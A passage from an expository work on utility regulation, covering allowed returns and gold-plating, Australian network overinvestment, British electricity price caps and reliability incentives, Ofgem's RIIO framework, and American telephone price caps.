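The draft also suggests how the gap persists. The gap was about 0.14 points wider for each additional year between reviews, which fits the earlier point that American utilities file for a review when it suits them. Regulators also tended to round the return to a whole number, although a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars.

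Two doubts remain about whether higher allowed returns lead to more investment. A regulator might allow a utility a higher return because it wants the utility to build more, in which case the investment plan would be causing the return. A utility can also enlarge its asset base by taking over equipment that another company already owns, which adds nothing to the network. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis take no position on how much capital would be best, and they note that other problems, such as difficulty getting permits, may lead utilities to build too little.

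### Excess equipment and excess reliability

None of these studies shows that customers received more reliability than they would have been willing to pay for. Scrubbers and over-efficient boilers do not prevent power cuts. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis come closest, because most power cuts begin on the local networks where they found the extra investment, but they did not measure power cuts.

McKay drew the line between the two kinds of excess more sharply than anyone else. He classed surplus generating capacity as gold-plating, not as evidence for Averch and Johnson, because it does not replace fuel. By his account, some American utilities kept spare capacity of 15% above peak demand, while others kept enough to cover the loss of their two largest generators. More refined methods set a probability of having to cut customers off, but that probability was itself arbitrary. Regulators discussed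 it without formally setting it, and it seems to have settled wherever customers did not complain much. Spare capacity chosen in this way could easily exceed what customers would pay for, but the cause would be an engineering convention, which would apply even if the company earned nothing extra on the capacity.

An allowed return can also favour the wrong way of improving reliability. Hurricane Beryl cut off 2.7 million customers around Houston in July 2024, and more than a million still had no power four days later. Knowledge Problem's *Regulation and Utility Performance* (2024), a commentary on electricity policy, observed that the local network company would earn a return on replacing wooden poles with metal ones but not on trimming trees. One storm cannot show that the company trimmed too little, and one result in the 2025 draft points the other way. A one-point increase in the gap went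 with about 5% more spending on operating the distribution network, though the draft suggests this might simply be the cost of running the additional equipment.

### Reliability by licence in New South Wales and Queensland

The Australian dispute over gold-plating concerned reliability because state governments had set explicit reliability standards. In New South Wales and Queensland, the governments also owned the electricity distributors. Queensland tightened its requirements after a 2004 inquiry into power cuts, and New South Wales put design rules into its distributors' licences in 2005 and strengthened them in 2007. Broadly, the rules required important parts of the network to keep working after a major component failed. Distributors had to install spare equipment even where a failure was unlikely and would affect few people.

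Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, found in a 2013 report on electricity networks that average electricity prices had risen by 70% in real terms between June 2007 and December 2012. It named network costs as the main cause in most states and blamed them partly on inefficient companies and flawed regulation. The Grattan Institute, a think tank, estimated in 2018 that the asset base of the networks in eastern and southern Australia had grown from about A$50 billion in 2005 to about A$90 billion, and that up to A$20 billion of this was unnecessary.

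Regulators set five-year caps for these companies, on total revenue in Queensland and on average prices in New South Wales, rather than using pure cost-of-service regulation. But they built each cap from forecasts of running costs, depreciation and a return on the asset base, so a company that persuaded the regulator it needed more equipment got a higher cap. For 2009 to 2014, the allowed return in New South Wales was about 10% after the companies won an appeal. The allowance was based on the financing costs of a private company, but the state-owned companies borrowed more cheaply through their state treasury.

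Under the rules, the regulator also had to add any spending above the forecast to the asset base at the next review, without checking whether it had been worthwhile. The incentive to overspend depended on timing. In the earlier example, equipment costs 100, lasts 25 years and earns 6% when investors need 5%. A company that bought it without an allowance in the last year of a five-year period would bear a cost of 9 in that year and then earn about 12 more than its investors needed over the remaining 24 years. If it bought the same equipment in the first year, it would bear about 43 before the review and recover only about 8 afterwards. Overspending was therefore profitable only near the end of a period, unless the excess return was much larger.

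The allowed return cannot fully explain the rise in network costs in New South Wales and Queensland, because Victoria's privately owned networks came under the same national rules and their costs rose much less. Victoria's network planners weighed the cost of new equipment against the likely cost of power cuts, while New South Wales and Queensland required spare equipment. The Productivity Commission considered both the reliability standards and state ownership part of the problem.

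The network companies had a reasonable defence. Much of their equipment dated from the 1960s and 1970s and was due for replacement, and their licences required them to follow the design rules. They also expected air conditioning to keep raising peak demand, which is expensive to serve. The Productivity Commission calculated that peaks lasting less than 40 hours a year accounted for about a quarter of retail bills in New South Wales. But electricity consumption began to fall around 2009, as households installed solar panels and used power more carefully, and some of the new capacity was not needed. The companies could not have foreseen all of this, but they prepared the forecasts on which they would earn a return, and the rules made it hard for the regulator to substitute its own.

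The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the rules for the national market, asked in 2012 whether customers in New South Wales were getting more reliability than they wanted. It found that the savings from lower standards would exceed the value customers placed on avoiding the extra minutes without power. This is evidence of excess reliability in the strict sense. But bills could fall only slightly, because customers would go on paying for equipment already installed.

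Later that year the commission changed the rules. The regulator could now keep inefficient overspending out of the asset base, and it had more freedom to reject forecasts and set the return. The regulator later introduced a scheme under which a company bears 30% of any overspending, whatever the year, which removed the advantage of delaying overspending until the end of the period. New South Wales dropped its design rules in 2014. For the period that began that year, the regulator cut the allowed return there to below 7%, and the companies challenged its decisions in court.

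Australia also has a national scheme under which a distributor gains or loses up to 5% of its revenue depending on how many power cuts its customers have and how long they last. The rates are based on surveys of what customers would pay to avoid power cuts. Queensland's distributors joined in 2010 with a smaller share of their revenue at stake. Payments in New South Wales did not begin until 2015, so they did not contribute to the state's building programme. The regulator resets each distributor's targets every five years based on its recent average performance, so the distributor keeps the value of a lasting improvement for only about five years. The incentive to overspend on reliability is therefore weaker than Ovaere's figures for Australia imply.

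Changing the rules could not undo the investment already made. In 2018 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission found that household electricity prices had risen by 56% in real terms over ten years, and that network costs were the largest cause. It recommended that the governments of New South Wales, Queensland and Tasmania write down the value of their networks or give customers an equivalent rebate, because customers would otherwise pay a return on the surplus equipment for decades.

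## British electricity distribution: price caps and payments for fewer power cuts

From 1990 to 2002, Britain's electricity distributors worked under price caps that started loose and became much tighter. If reliability slipped, they risked only having to compensate individual customers. Recorded power cuts fell slightly in those years, though they should have risen if price caps lower quality. Since 2002 the regulator has rewarded companies for reducing power cuts and fined them for missing their targets. Service has improved further, but the payments still exclude severe storms and give little weight to very long cuts.

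### A loose cap and three reductions

The government privatised the industry in 1990. Twelve regional companies took over the local wires in England and Wales, while two Scottish companies kept both their wires and their power stations. The Department of Energy set the first price caps before the sale, without consulting the new regulator, and made them generous so that investors would buy the shares. Jamasb and Pollitt (2007) report in *Incentive Regulation of Electricity Distribution Networks* that some companies could raise their prices by up to 2.5 percentage points a year more than inflation. Revenue per unit of electricity averaged 22% above its level before privatisation, and profits and share prices rose sharply.

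Littlechild, who had proposed the RPI-X formula for British Telecom, now headed the Office of Electricity Regulation (Offer). In August 1994 he announced that distribution charges would fall by 11 to 17% the following April and then by 2% a year in real terms. A high takeover bid for the Northern company soon afterwards suggested that investors still expected large savings. Offer reopened the cap, cut charges by another 10 to 13% in 1996 and raised the annual real-terms cut to 3%. After that, the companies had reason to doubt that they could keep very large profits until the next review. The third cap, in 2000, reduced revenue by an average of 23.4% immediately and by 3% a year afterwards, although part of the initial cut only moved costs to the separate businesses that sold electricity to customers.

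The companies cut their operating costs by almost 30% in real terms by 2002. Labour productivity nearly doubled between 1990/91 and 1997/98, and the number of customers per employee rose from 309 to 681 over the decade. The regulator calculated that a company kept 27% of the present value of a saving made at the start of a five-year period, but only 6% of one made in the final year.

### Compensation for slow repairs

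Offer's main protection for customers was a set of guaranteed standards, ten at first and eleven from 1998. A company that missed one had to compensate the customer. Under the 2005 version, a household that waited more than 18 hours for its power to return in normal weather received £50, plus £25 for every further 12 hours, and the company paid £20 for a missed appointment. Offer also set standards for each company's network as a whole and tightened them over time.

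The compensation was mainly for slow repairs, so a company whose network failed often but recovered quickly owed little. Waddams Price and colleagues (2002), cited by Jamasb and Pollitt, found no direct evidence on whether the arrangements had worked.

### The record of the 1990s

The average number of interruptions per 100 customers fell from 87.3 a year in 1995 to 85.8 in 2000, according to industry figures in *Benchmarking and Incentive Regulation of Quality of Service* (Giannakis, Jamasb and Pollitt, 2003). The average customer lost power a little less than once a year at both dates. The time customers lost to planned cuts fell from 16.3 minutes a year to 9.4, and the time lost to faults fell by a smaller proportion.

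These figures are weak evidence of improvement. Interruptions fell by less than 2%, while Ofgem, the energy regulator that replaced Offer in 1999, estimated that the companies' measurements could be wrong by up to 30%. Jamasb and Pollitt argue that such errors affect the level of a series more than its trend, which is true as long as each company keeps making the same errors. The larger fall in planned cuts is also ambiguous, because a company can reduce them by working on live equipment, by feeding customers from another line, or by doing less maintenance.

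Giannakis and colleagues looked for a trade-off between cost and quality by comparing all 14 companies from 1991/92 to 1998/99. They used data envelopment analysis, which measures each company against the best of the others. If two companies run identical networks and one spends 80 a year and the other 100, the first scores 1 and the second 0.8, because the second could do the same work with 80% of the money. When there are several measures, the method compares each company with the weighted mix of the others that delivers at least as much with the least input.

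The outputs in this case were the number of customers, the electricity delivered and the length of the network. In one version of the model, the input was total spending. In another, Giannakis and colleagues treated power cuts as the input, using both their number and the total time customers spent without supply. A company scored well in that version if it served a given network with few and short cuts. Four companies illustrate the range of average scores:

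| Company | Score on total cost | Score on power cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Yorkshire | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| London | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Midlands | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| South Wales | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Across the 14 companies, the correlation between the two scores was only 0.28, and it fell to 0.11 when the model compared companies only with others of similar size. Low-cost companies therefore did not reliably have either high or low quality. If companies had saved money mainly by letting service decline, the low-cost ones would have had reliably low quality. The scores do not adjust for geography. London's cables run underground, sheltered from storms and trees, so its perfect score is weak evidence of good management.

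Service improved slowly. On average, better quality added about 3% to productivity over four years, while lower total spending relative to output added about 20%. The quality index fell at only one of the 14 companies. Companies whose efficiency moved closer to that of the best performers also tended to improve their quality (the correlation was 0.59), which would fit Kidokoro's idea that some effort both saves money and improves service. But some of the correlation arose because the efficiency measure already included power cuts.

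### What would have happened without the cap

All 14 companies came under price caps at the same time, so there is no uncapped British distributor to compare them with. The years before privatisation are little help, and Giannakis and colleagues even dropped 1990/91 because its interruption figures looked anomalous. For costs, Domah and Pollitt (2001) assumed that the companies' unit costs would have fallen by 2% a year without privatisation, and measured the benefits of the reform against that. A similar estimate for power cuts would have to allow for better switchgear and remote control, which might have improved reliability under any owner.

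Quality might have held up for other reasons. A long-standing engineering standard, P2, required networks to be able to restore supply within set times after equipment failed, which limited how much spare capacity companies could cut. The caps also included money for new equipment, although companies gained by delaying the spending.

Cables and transformers last for decades, so delaying investment could have done damage that did not yet show up in the interruption figures. For 2005 to 2010, Ofgem raised the companies' allowance for capital spending by 45%, from £3.9 billion to £5.6 billion, mainly to modernise the networks. The companies may have neglected the networks, but equipment from the building boom of the 1950s and 1960s may also have reached the end of its life. Jamasb and Pollitt conclude more narrowly that a regulator cannot tell from comparing companies' costs when a whole industry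 needs to renew its equipment.

The evidence makes a collapse in reliability during the 1990s very unlikely. It does not rule out that measurement error hid a small decline, that the equipment slowly deteriorated, or that reliability would have improved more without the caps.

### How Ofgem began to pay for reliability

By the 2000 price review, both Ofgem and the companies wanted to link payments to reliability, but the measurements were not good enough. Ofgem therefore ran a two-year project before introducing what became the Interruptions Incentive Scheme.

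In September 2000 Ofgem defined two measures of power cuts. Customer interruptions are the number of cuts a year per 100 customers, and customer minutes lost are the average number of minutes a year that a customer is without power. Both include only cuts of three minutes or more. Ofgem then told the companies to install systems that could measure both with 95% accuracy by April 2002, and an independent auditor checked the systems and the first full year of data that summer.

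Each company received its own targets, based on its past performance. From April 2002, a company that did better than its target could collect more revenue, and one that did worse had to collect less:

payment = rate × (target − actual result)

Ofgem limited the payments because it was adding the scheme in the middle of a price control period, when the companies had not planned for the risk. The limit was about 2% of revenue, or £4 million a year for an average company. It raised the stakes at the next price review:

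| Share of revenue at stake | 2002–05 | 2005–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes lost | ±1.25% | ±1.8% |
| Number of interruptions | ±0.5% | ±1.2% |
| Storm compensation | up to −1% | up to −2% |

From 2005, a company could lose at most 4% of its revenue under all the quality payments combined, but there was no overall limit on what it could gain.

As in Australia, resetting the targets every five years limited what a company could gain from a lasting improvement. Ofgem tried to soften this by promising the best performers less demanding standards in the next period.

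### What a lost minute is worth

Frontier Economics, a consultancy that advised Ofgem in 2003, thought the early rates probably did not match what reliability was worth to customers. Ofgem now starts from the value of lost load, an estimate of what each megawatt-hour lost in a power cut costs customers. For the price control that begins in 2028, Ofgem's *ED3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2026) adopts a value of £24,040 per megawatt-hour. The figure comes from a study by the companies' trade association, which averaged the estimated costs of actual interruptions, weighted by the number of customers each one affected. The study also included a value that varied with circumstances, but Ofgem preferred a single figure for clarity.

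Consider a company with 2 million customers who each use 1 kilowatt on average. If every customer loses one minute, the company fails to deliver

2,000,000 × 1 kW × 1/60 hour ≈ 33,300 kWh, or 33.3 megawatt-hours

At £24,040 each, those megawatt-hours are worth about £800,000. If the target is 35 minutes and the result is 38, the company would forfeit £2.4 million at full value. If the result is 32 minutes, it would gain the same amount. A separate rate and target apply to the number of interruptions.

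The actual rates for 2028 may be lower, because Ofgem has not yet decided how strong the incentive should be. By Ovaere's reasoning, they should be lower if the company bears only part of any extra cost.

If 200 homes in a village lose power for 24 hours, the total is 288,000 customer-minutes, the same as if 20,000 homes in a town lose power for a little over 14 minutes. Either event costs the company about £115,000 for lost minutes, but the one in the town also adds 100 times as many interruptions to its count. A company that wants to improve its figures will therefore usually spend money first on the parts of its network that serve the most customers.

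Automatic switches are profitable for a similar reason. Suppose a fault would cut off 2,000 homes for an hour, and a switch reconnects 1,500 of them within a minute. Those 1,500 homes then count in neither measure, which saves the company about £36,000 for lost minutes alone. Most customers would probably prefer a one-minute cut to an hour without power, so the company is paid for a real improvement. But the scheme gives it no financial reason to reduce the short cuts that remain.

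### Results since 2002

The recorded number of interruptions rose after 2000, then fell towards 2005. New measuring systems changed some companies' figures during this period, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise was real. Ofgem's *Annual report* for 2024/25, which charts both measures from 2001/02, finds clear evidence of progress over the whole period. Theory predicts such progress in the aspects of service that earn a payment. The payments may not be the only cause, because Ofgem also gave the companies money to invest in quality. The 2000 cap included £2.30 per customer a year for that purpose, and better service was one aim of the larger allowances for 2005 to 2010.

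The current price control began in April 2023 with targets that Ofgem made deliberately hard. Over its first two years, the companies incurred a net penalty of £50.89 million for interruptions, in 2020/21 prices. The figure is provisional, because Ofgem had not finished checking which storms to exclude. The 14 networks now belong to six groups:

| Group | Interruption payments, 2023–25 (£m) | Share of the maximum reward | Spending compared with allowance |
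|---|---|---|---|
| SP Energy Networks | +4.85 | 9% | −4% |
| SP Electricity North West | +1.30 | 5% | −9% |
| UK Power Networks | −6.32 | −8% | −6% |
| National Grid | −14.02 | −13% | −7% |
| Scottish and Southern | −17.98 | −33% | +4% |
| Northern Powergrid | −18.72 | −40% | −13% |

Despite the penalties, most companies had fewer and shorter cuts in the second year than in the first. One exception was National Grid in south-west England, where results worsened on both measures. The net penalty across all companies fell from about £30 million to about £21 million.

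As in the 1990s, low spending and poor reliability do not go together consistently. Northern Powergrid seems to have saved money at the expense of service, since it spent £137 million less than its allowance and had the largest penalty for interruptions. If it keeps about half of what it saves, a lasting underspend would be worth nearly £70 million to the company, far more than the penalty. But it expects to spend its full allowance by 2028, and the other groups do not fit the pattern. SP Electricity North West also underspent heavily and earned a reward, while Scottish and Southern overspent and had a penalty almost as large as Northern Powergrid's.

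The condition of the equipment is a more worrying sign. Ofgem also sets each company a target for reducing the risk that ageing assets will fail. Two years into the five-year period, an even pace would have completed 40% of the work, but Northern Powergrid had delivered 22% and National Grid, the fastest group, 36%. All the companies forecast that they will catch up. If they do not, the effect on interruptions may take years to appear.

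### Storms and very long cuts

Ofgem leaves severe storms out of both measures because a company cannot control the weather. A storm counts as severe if it causes more than eight times the ten-year daily average number of faults on the higher-voltage lines. A company that averages 20 such faults a day can exclude a storm that causes more than 160.

During an excluded storm, the only payments that depend on how quickly a company restores supply are those under the guaranteed standards. The company owes compensation after 24 hours, or after 48 hours in a more severe storm. Under the 2005 rules, a household received £25 at that point and £25 for each further 12 hours, up to £200. In the milder category of storm, payments reached this limit after 108 hours, so the company owed nothing more for a longer delay. Customers also had to claim the money. Storm Arwen in November 2021 left some homes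 without electricity for more than a week, and the companies are still carrying out work they promised afterwards.

Long cuts in normal weather count towards the targets, but a licence area with 2 million customers can have many of them without much effect on its average. In its 2026 decision, Ofgem acknowledges that the averages can obscure what happens to customers who have long cuts. Most respondents to its consultation wanted a stronger incentive for cuts of more than 12 hours. Northern Powergrid argued that the existing incentive was sufficient, and several companies noted that a slow, permanent repair may be better than a quick one that later fails. UK Power Networks supported a new incentive but warned that much faster repairs might require staff to work in several shifts.

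### Ofgem's decisions for 2028 to 2033

Ofgem decided in May 2026 to keep the scheme for the price control that starts in April 2028. It left the treatment of storms and long cuts open until 2027, but said it might raise the storm threshold from eight to thirteen times the daily average if severe storms have become more frequent. In the earlier example, a storm would then need more than 260 faults to qualify, so more bad weather would count against the company. National Grid thought no change was necessary, because more storms raise the average and therefore the threshold. SP Energy Networks objected that raising the threshold means assuming the networks will fail to keep up with the changing climate.

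Three companies suggested a gradual exemption in which, for example, a moderately severe storm would count at half weight. Ofgem rejected it because companies would have less reason to reconnect customers quickly in storms that now count in full.

Ofgem also kept short power cuts out of the scheme. They do little harm to most households but can be serious for sewage works, emergency services and people who depend on medical equipment. Ofgem reasoned that a general payment would reward companies for reducing short cuts for everyone, without directing the work towards those customers. Instead, each company must submit a reliability strategy that identifies who suffers most from short or repeated cuts and sets out how the company plans to help them.

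A separate fund pays to improve the lines of customers with the least reliable supply. To qualify, customers must have had at least 12 higher-voltage interruptions in three years, including at least two in each year. From 2028, the yearly minimum will fall to one. Citizens Advice, a consumer organisation, wanted a national minimum standard of reliability instead, but Ofgem feared that companies already doing better would let their service slip to the minimum.

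The companies will have to make more planned cuts as they rebuild their networks for electric cars and heating. Under the current method for setting targets, they expect to pay penalties for this work. UK Power Networks proposed reducing the rate for planned cuts to zero, but Ofgem refused to do so without another incentive to keep the cuts short.

For storms, Ofgem is relying more on inspection and planning than on payments. It will set up an Asset Health Inspectorate to check the condition of equipment on site, and the companies must test their plans against future weather. They will also report new measures of climate resilience, but no payments will depend on these measures at first. Ofgem wants the networks to be at least as resilient in the climate of 2080 as they are today, although it concedes that there is no single, established baseline for their current resilience.

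## RIIO: British network regulation built around outputs and innovation funding

In October 2010 Ofgem announced that it would replace RPI-X with RIIO ("revenue = incentives + innovation + outputs") for the companies that run Britain's gas and electricity networks. RIIO still limits what a company may collect for several years at a time, but it ties more of the money to results and specified work, and it pays separately for research. It took effect in 2013 for gas and the high-voltage transmission grid, and in 2015 for local electricity networks, where payments for fewer power cuts became one of many incentives.

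### Why Ofgem replaced RPI-X

Jenkins (2011) headed the two-year review known as RPI-X@20, and acknowledges in *RIIO Economics* that her assessment is not independent. She gives two reasons for replacing RPI-X with RIIO. The first is that climate policy would require the networks to connect wind farms and serve new kinds of demand, and nobody knew how much, where or when. The second is that RPI-X had developed faults.

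In her account, companies cut costs but paid less attention to what they delivered. Ofgem kept adding quality incentives to correct this, until the system became complicated. Companies planned around the five-year review and dealt mainly with the regulator, seldom with their customers. They gained more from some kinds of saving than from others, which arguably favoured building new equipment. They also did little research.

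Buchanan (2010), Ofgem's chief executive, exaggerated in *RIIO*, a presentation to City investors, by listing "no money for R&D" among the features of the system RIIO replaced. Ajayi, Anaya and Pollitt (2021), in *Incentive regulation, productivity growth and environmental effects*, describe an innovation incentive from 2005 and a fund of about £500 million for low-carbon technology from 2010. Ofgem had also begun to treat local electricity companies' running and capital costs alike in 2010, so RIIO extended several changes already under way.

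### Business plans

A RIIO review starts with each company's business plan, which sets out what the company will deliver and at what cost. For the controls that began in April 2026, the companies submitted their plans in December 2024, after independent stakeholder groups had challenged the plans. Ofgem first proposed to allow 74% of the baseline spending the companies had requested and finally allowed 85%, according to *RIIO-3 Final Determinations*, a review by the consultancy Oxera.

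Companies know their costs better than Ofgem does and profit from a generous allowance, so Ofgem rewards good business plans and penalises poor ones. The rewards and penalties for 2026 ranged from −11.8 to +11.8 basis points of return on equity. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so a company with £1 billion of equity would gain or lose at most about £1.2 million a year.

### Sharing the savings

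Ofgem then sets an allowance for totex, meaning running costs and capital spending together, and the company keeps or bears a fixed share of any difference:

company's gain = share × (allowance − actual spending)

If the allowance is 100 and the company's share is 50%, a company that spends 90 keeps 5 and customers get 5. If it spends 110, it bears 5 and customers pay the other 5. Because the share is the same in every year, a company has no reason to delay a saving until after a review.

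Totex sharing also addresses companies' preference for buying equipment over spending on running costs. Suppose a substation will be overloaded on winter evenings. A new transformer costs 10, while paying customers to use less power then costs 6. Between 2007 and 2013, transmission companies kept 25% of what they saved on capital. A company that kept 25% of capital savings but bore its running costs in full would gain 2.5 by not building and lose 6 by paying customers, so it would build. Under totex sharing, it pays customers 6 instead of spending 10 and keeps 2 of the 4 saved. Ofgem also adds a preset proportion of total spending to the asset base whatever the company buys, so building earns no extra return.

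According to the National Audit Office's *Electricity networks* (2020), customers received 30 to 55% of savings under the first RIIO controls. Ofgem proposed raising their share to 50 to 85% for the second.

### Rewards, penalties and unpaid targets

Other payments depend on results. The local electricity companies received or lost these sums in the first two years of their current control, which runs from 2023 to 2028:

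| Aspect of service | Net payment, 2023–25 (£m) |
|---|---|
| Making better use of existing capacity | +58.1 |
| Help for vulnerable customers | +25.1 |
| Customer satisfaction | +15.6 |
| Speed of small connections | +14.8 |
| Large connections | −0.7 |
| Complaints | −4.5 |
| Power cuts | −50.9 |
| Total | +57.4 |

The largest reward depends on a stakeholder survey and an expert panel's scores, which are harder to audit than the minutes customers spend without power.

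Ofgem also publishes results against environmental targets, which the companies set themselves and which carry no payment. In 2024/25, 12 of the 14 networks missed at least one. The companies pumped 19% more oil into old oil-filled cables to replace what had leaked, and their emissions of sulphur hexafluoride, an extremely potent greenhouse gas used in switchgear, were the highest since at least 2015. But 12 networks connected small customers faster than the year before. This is what theory predicts when a regulator pays for some results and only publishes others, and it casts doubt on whether publishing results improves them when customers cannot switch networks. However, Ofgem attributes much of the leakage to ageing equipment, and one year of data is weak evidence.

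### Work that a company must do or refund

Totex sharing alone would let a company profit by leaving work undone. Suppose its allowance includes 100 for replacing 10 kilometres of pipe. If it replaces 8 kilometres for 80, it appears to have saved 20 and keeps half of that. Ofgem prevents this by making the work a price control deliverable and taking back the 20 for the missing 2 kilometres. A company that replaces all 10 kilometres for 90 still keeps half of the 10 it saves.

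Deliverables suit work that Ofgem can specify in advance, such as the 2,200 fault-detecting sensors that Electricity North West agreed to install. After two years it had fitted 46% of them and spent 44% of the money. Where the amount of work is uncertain, a volume driver pays a set sum per unit, such as each pole-mounted transformer that a company replaces because it probably contains toxic chemicals. A reopener lets Ofgem change the allowance mid-period once a need or its cost becomes clearer. For cyber security, the 2026 controls combine deliverables and a reopener with a "use it or lose it" allowance, so a company cannot keep unspent security money as profit.

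### Paying for lower risk before equipment fails

The Network Asset Risk Metric covers deterioration that the power-cut figures do not yet show. For each piece of equipment, the company estimates

risk = chance of failure in a year × cost of a failure

and adds up the results. If an old switch has a 2% chance of failing and a failure would cost £500,000, its risk is £10,000 a year. A new switch with a 0.1% chance brings that down to £500, and the company counts the £9,500 towards a five-year target. Ofgem adjusts the company's money if it misses the target, so replacing worn equipment matters financially even if nothing has failed.

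The method depends on estimates. Engineers can check the failure rate of common switches against experience, but they have little evidence about rare disasters, so both numbers are then largely a matter of judgement.

The local electricity companies are behind on these targets. Two years into the five-year period, they have delivered only 22 to 36%. Northern Powergrid, the slowest, averaged 11% of its target a year and now needs to average 26% a year to meet it. Their spending was much closer to plan, at £8.2 billion, 5% below the allowance of £8.6 billion.

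Ofgem explains that most companies schedule planning and procurement first and physical work later. Suppliers have also been short of equipment, and demand for new connections has been lower than forecast. The companies expect to end the period about 2% over their allowances, which suggests that they are postponing the work and do not intend to keep the unspent money. Scottish and Southern, the one group that has overspent, is also behind, at 30% of its target.

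Postponement still leaves customers depending on the worn equipment for longer, and a company gains little by finishing early because the target covers the whole five years. All six groups also plan to speed up in the same three years, when they will compete for the same contractors and transformers.

### Why a capped company does little research

Research costs money upfront, and the savings often come only after the next review has passed them to customers. Suppose a project costs 10 in the first year and saves 4 a year from the fourth year onwards. Under a five-year cap, the company collects two years of savings, or 8, and so loses 2 on a project that might save 68 over twenty years. Under an eight-year cap, it collects 20. Sharing does not change the comparison as long as it applies equally to the cost and the savings. The company has even less incentive to do the research if the project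 might fail or if some of the benefit goes to wind farms or other network companies.

Ofgem therefore made the first RIIO controls eight years long and also paid for research directly:

- The Network Innovation Allowance gives each company a set sum to spend on projects it chooses. Customers pay 90% and the company 10%. The local electricity companies spent £12.3 million in 2024/25, about 16% of their initial five-year allowance. That implies a total of roughly £69 million, or 0.3% of the £23 billion they expect to invest.
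- The Network Innovation Competition, which ran during the first RIIO controls, was a yearly contest for money to demonstrate new technology.
- The Strategic Innovation Fund replaced the competition and offers up to £450 million over the second controls. Ofgem sets the challenges and picks the winners, while Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, runs the process. Projects must pass through feasibility and development stages before they receive money for a full demonstration.

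The evidence on the results of innovation funding is weak. An evaluation that Ofgem commissioned of the main innovation fund for 2010 to 2015 found significant savings for customers and lower carbon emissions. But the National Audit Office noted that nobody knew how many of the projects would have gone ahead without the funding, and that by 2020 Ofgem had not commissioned a detailed independent evaluation of the RIIO funds.

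The Energy Networks Association, the trade association of the companies that received the money, projects benefits of over £14.3 billion from about £150 million of funding (*ENA Annual Innovation Summary Report 2025*, 2025). A return of 95 to 1 would be extraordinary. Ajayi and colleagues estimate that electricity network productivity grew by only about 1% a year between 1990 and 2019, although counting better service could add up to about one percentage point a year for local networks. Ofgem now wants companies to put more of what they develop into everyday use.

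### The dispute over returns

The eight-year controls also locked in Ofgem's mistakes. The National Audit Office found that the nine electricity network groups expected to earn an average real return on equity of 9.2%, and three of them around 10%. Ofgem had expected only the best performers to approach the top of its range, about 10.5%. It estimated the average return for companies listed on the London stock market at 5.25 to 5.75%, and network companies are usually a safer investment.

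Spending less than the allowance accounted for 1.2 points of the 9.2% return, and other performance payments for 1.5. Without either, the companies would still have earned 6.5%, more than the market average. The auditors blamed Ofgem for relying too much on past decisions and too little on current market evidence when it set the basic return, and estimated that this cost customers at least £800 million. The performance payments were also too easy to earn. Ofgem had set the targets for power cuts so far ahead that companies were beating them before the price control began.

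The companies disagreed that customers had done badly. In the Energy Networks Association's *ENA responds to the National Audit Office report on electricity networks* (2020), they cited a fall of almost a fifth in network costs and fewer, shorter power cuts. The auditors agreed that service was good but said costs had risen in recent years.

Ofgem considered changing the rules midway to recover some of the profit but decided against it. It feared that breaking its commitment would make investors wary and raise the borrowing costs that future customers pay for. Its predecessor, Offer, had changed its rules midway in 1995. The auditors found little evidence with which to judge whether doing so saves customers money overall. Four of the nine companies gave some of the money back voluntarily.

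For the second round, Ofgem cut its estimate of financing costs by 2.2 to 3.2 percentage points. It also proposed targets that it could update during the period and limits on extreme returns. It went back to five-year controls after finding no evidence that eight-year controls had produced the extra innovation it hoped for.

### The rules for 2026 to 2033

The controls for gas and electricity transmission and for local gas networks run from 2026 to 2031. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) sets the allowed return on equity at 6.12% for gas and 5.70% for electricity. It approves £28.7 billion at the start, out of about £90 billion that the networks may need. Electricity transmission accounts for most of the gap, with £10.7 billion approved out of a possible £70 billion or more. Ofgem will release much of the rest as projects become definite, so it remains far more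 involved than it would be if it only fixed a price at the start.

Gas transmission companies must return money for work they do not complete. Local gas networks received more for replacing old iron pipes because the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had changed its policy on mandatory replacement. One regulator decides what safety work is required and another provides the money, whereas many American states use surcharges to fund similar work.

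The next price control for local electricity networks begins in 2028. Ofgem's *ED3 Framework Decision* (2025) calls simply continuing with RIIO "insufficient", because demand may grow quickly and incentives to cut total spending can reward "doing less". Ofgem plans to reward a low cost per unit of work instead, and to reduce a company's funding if it does less than it promised.

Ofgem at first favoured building network capacity ahead of demand. By May 2026, with electric heating spreading more slowly than expected, it had decided to approve new capacity only when a company could show that the capacity was very likely to be needed (Ofgem, 2026). Companies must first try to manage with their existing network, for example by paying customers to charge their cars at night. They will submit their plans in December 2026, and Ofgem will decide on them by the end of 2027.

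These rules may discourage the substitution that totex sharing was meant to encourage. Oxera's *Ofgem’s RIIO-ED3 SSMD* (2026) explains that flexible demand will have its own allowance, so a company can no longer profit by spending 6 on it instead of 10 on a transformer. Ofgem has also not decided whether a company that avoids building the transformer will have delivered what it promised. If Ofgem decides it has not, the company could have to return the money for the transformer.

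## American telephone companies under state price caps

American telephone companies under price caps can be compared with uncapped ones, unlike British electricity companies, because each state regulates local service and the states gave up rate-of-return regulation at different times. Customers in states that adopted price caps had fewer faults and got new lines faster than those in states that kept rate-of-return regulation, but they waited longer for repairs.

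### How the states changed their rules

When AT&T broke up in 1984, regional companies took over most local telephone service. State commissions controlled their local prices. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national regulator, controlled what they charged long-distance carriers for connecting calls. Every state used rate-of-return regulation until the mid-1980s. Sappington counted the states under each rule from then on (a few had other arrangements):

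| Year | Rate of return | Moratorium on price reviews | Earnings sharing | Price cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1990 | 23 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 1993 | 17 | 5 | 22 | 3 |
| 1996 | 14 | 4 | 5 | 24 |
| 2000 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 40 |

Inflation had slowed and some large costs were falling, so the telephone companies were already asking for fewer price reviews. Many state commissions agreed to hold none for two to five years. When profits stayed moderate, the commissions tried earnings sharing and then price caps. They also expected growing competition to restrain the companies, which made controlling profits seem less important.

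States with the same kind of plan could have very different rules. Abel (2000), in *The Performance of the State Telecommunications Industry Under Price-Cap Regulation*, counted 22 states with price caps in 1995, while Sappington counted 9. Abel included plans that combined price caps with earnings sharing. Many plans also gave the company looser regulation in return for investment. Vermont required New England Telephone to spend more than $280 million on modernising its network between 1989 and 1991 before the state would suspend price reviews. California asked for $415 million in 1990.

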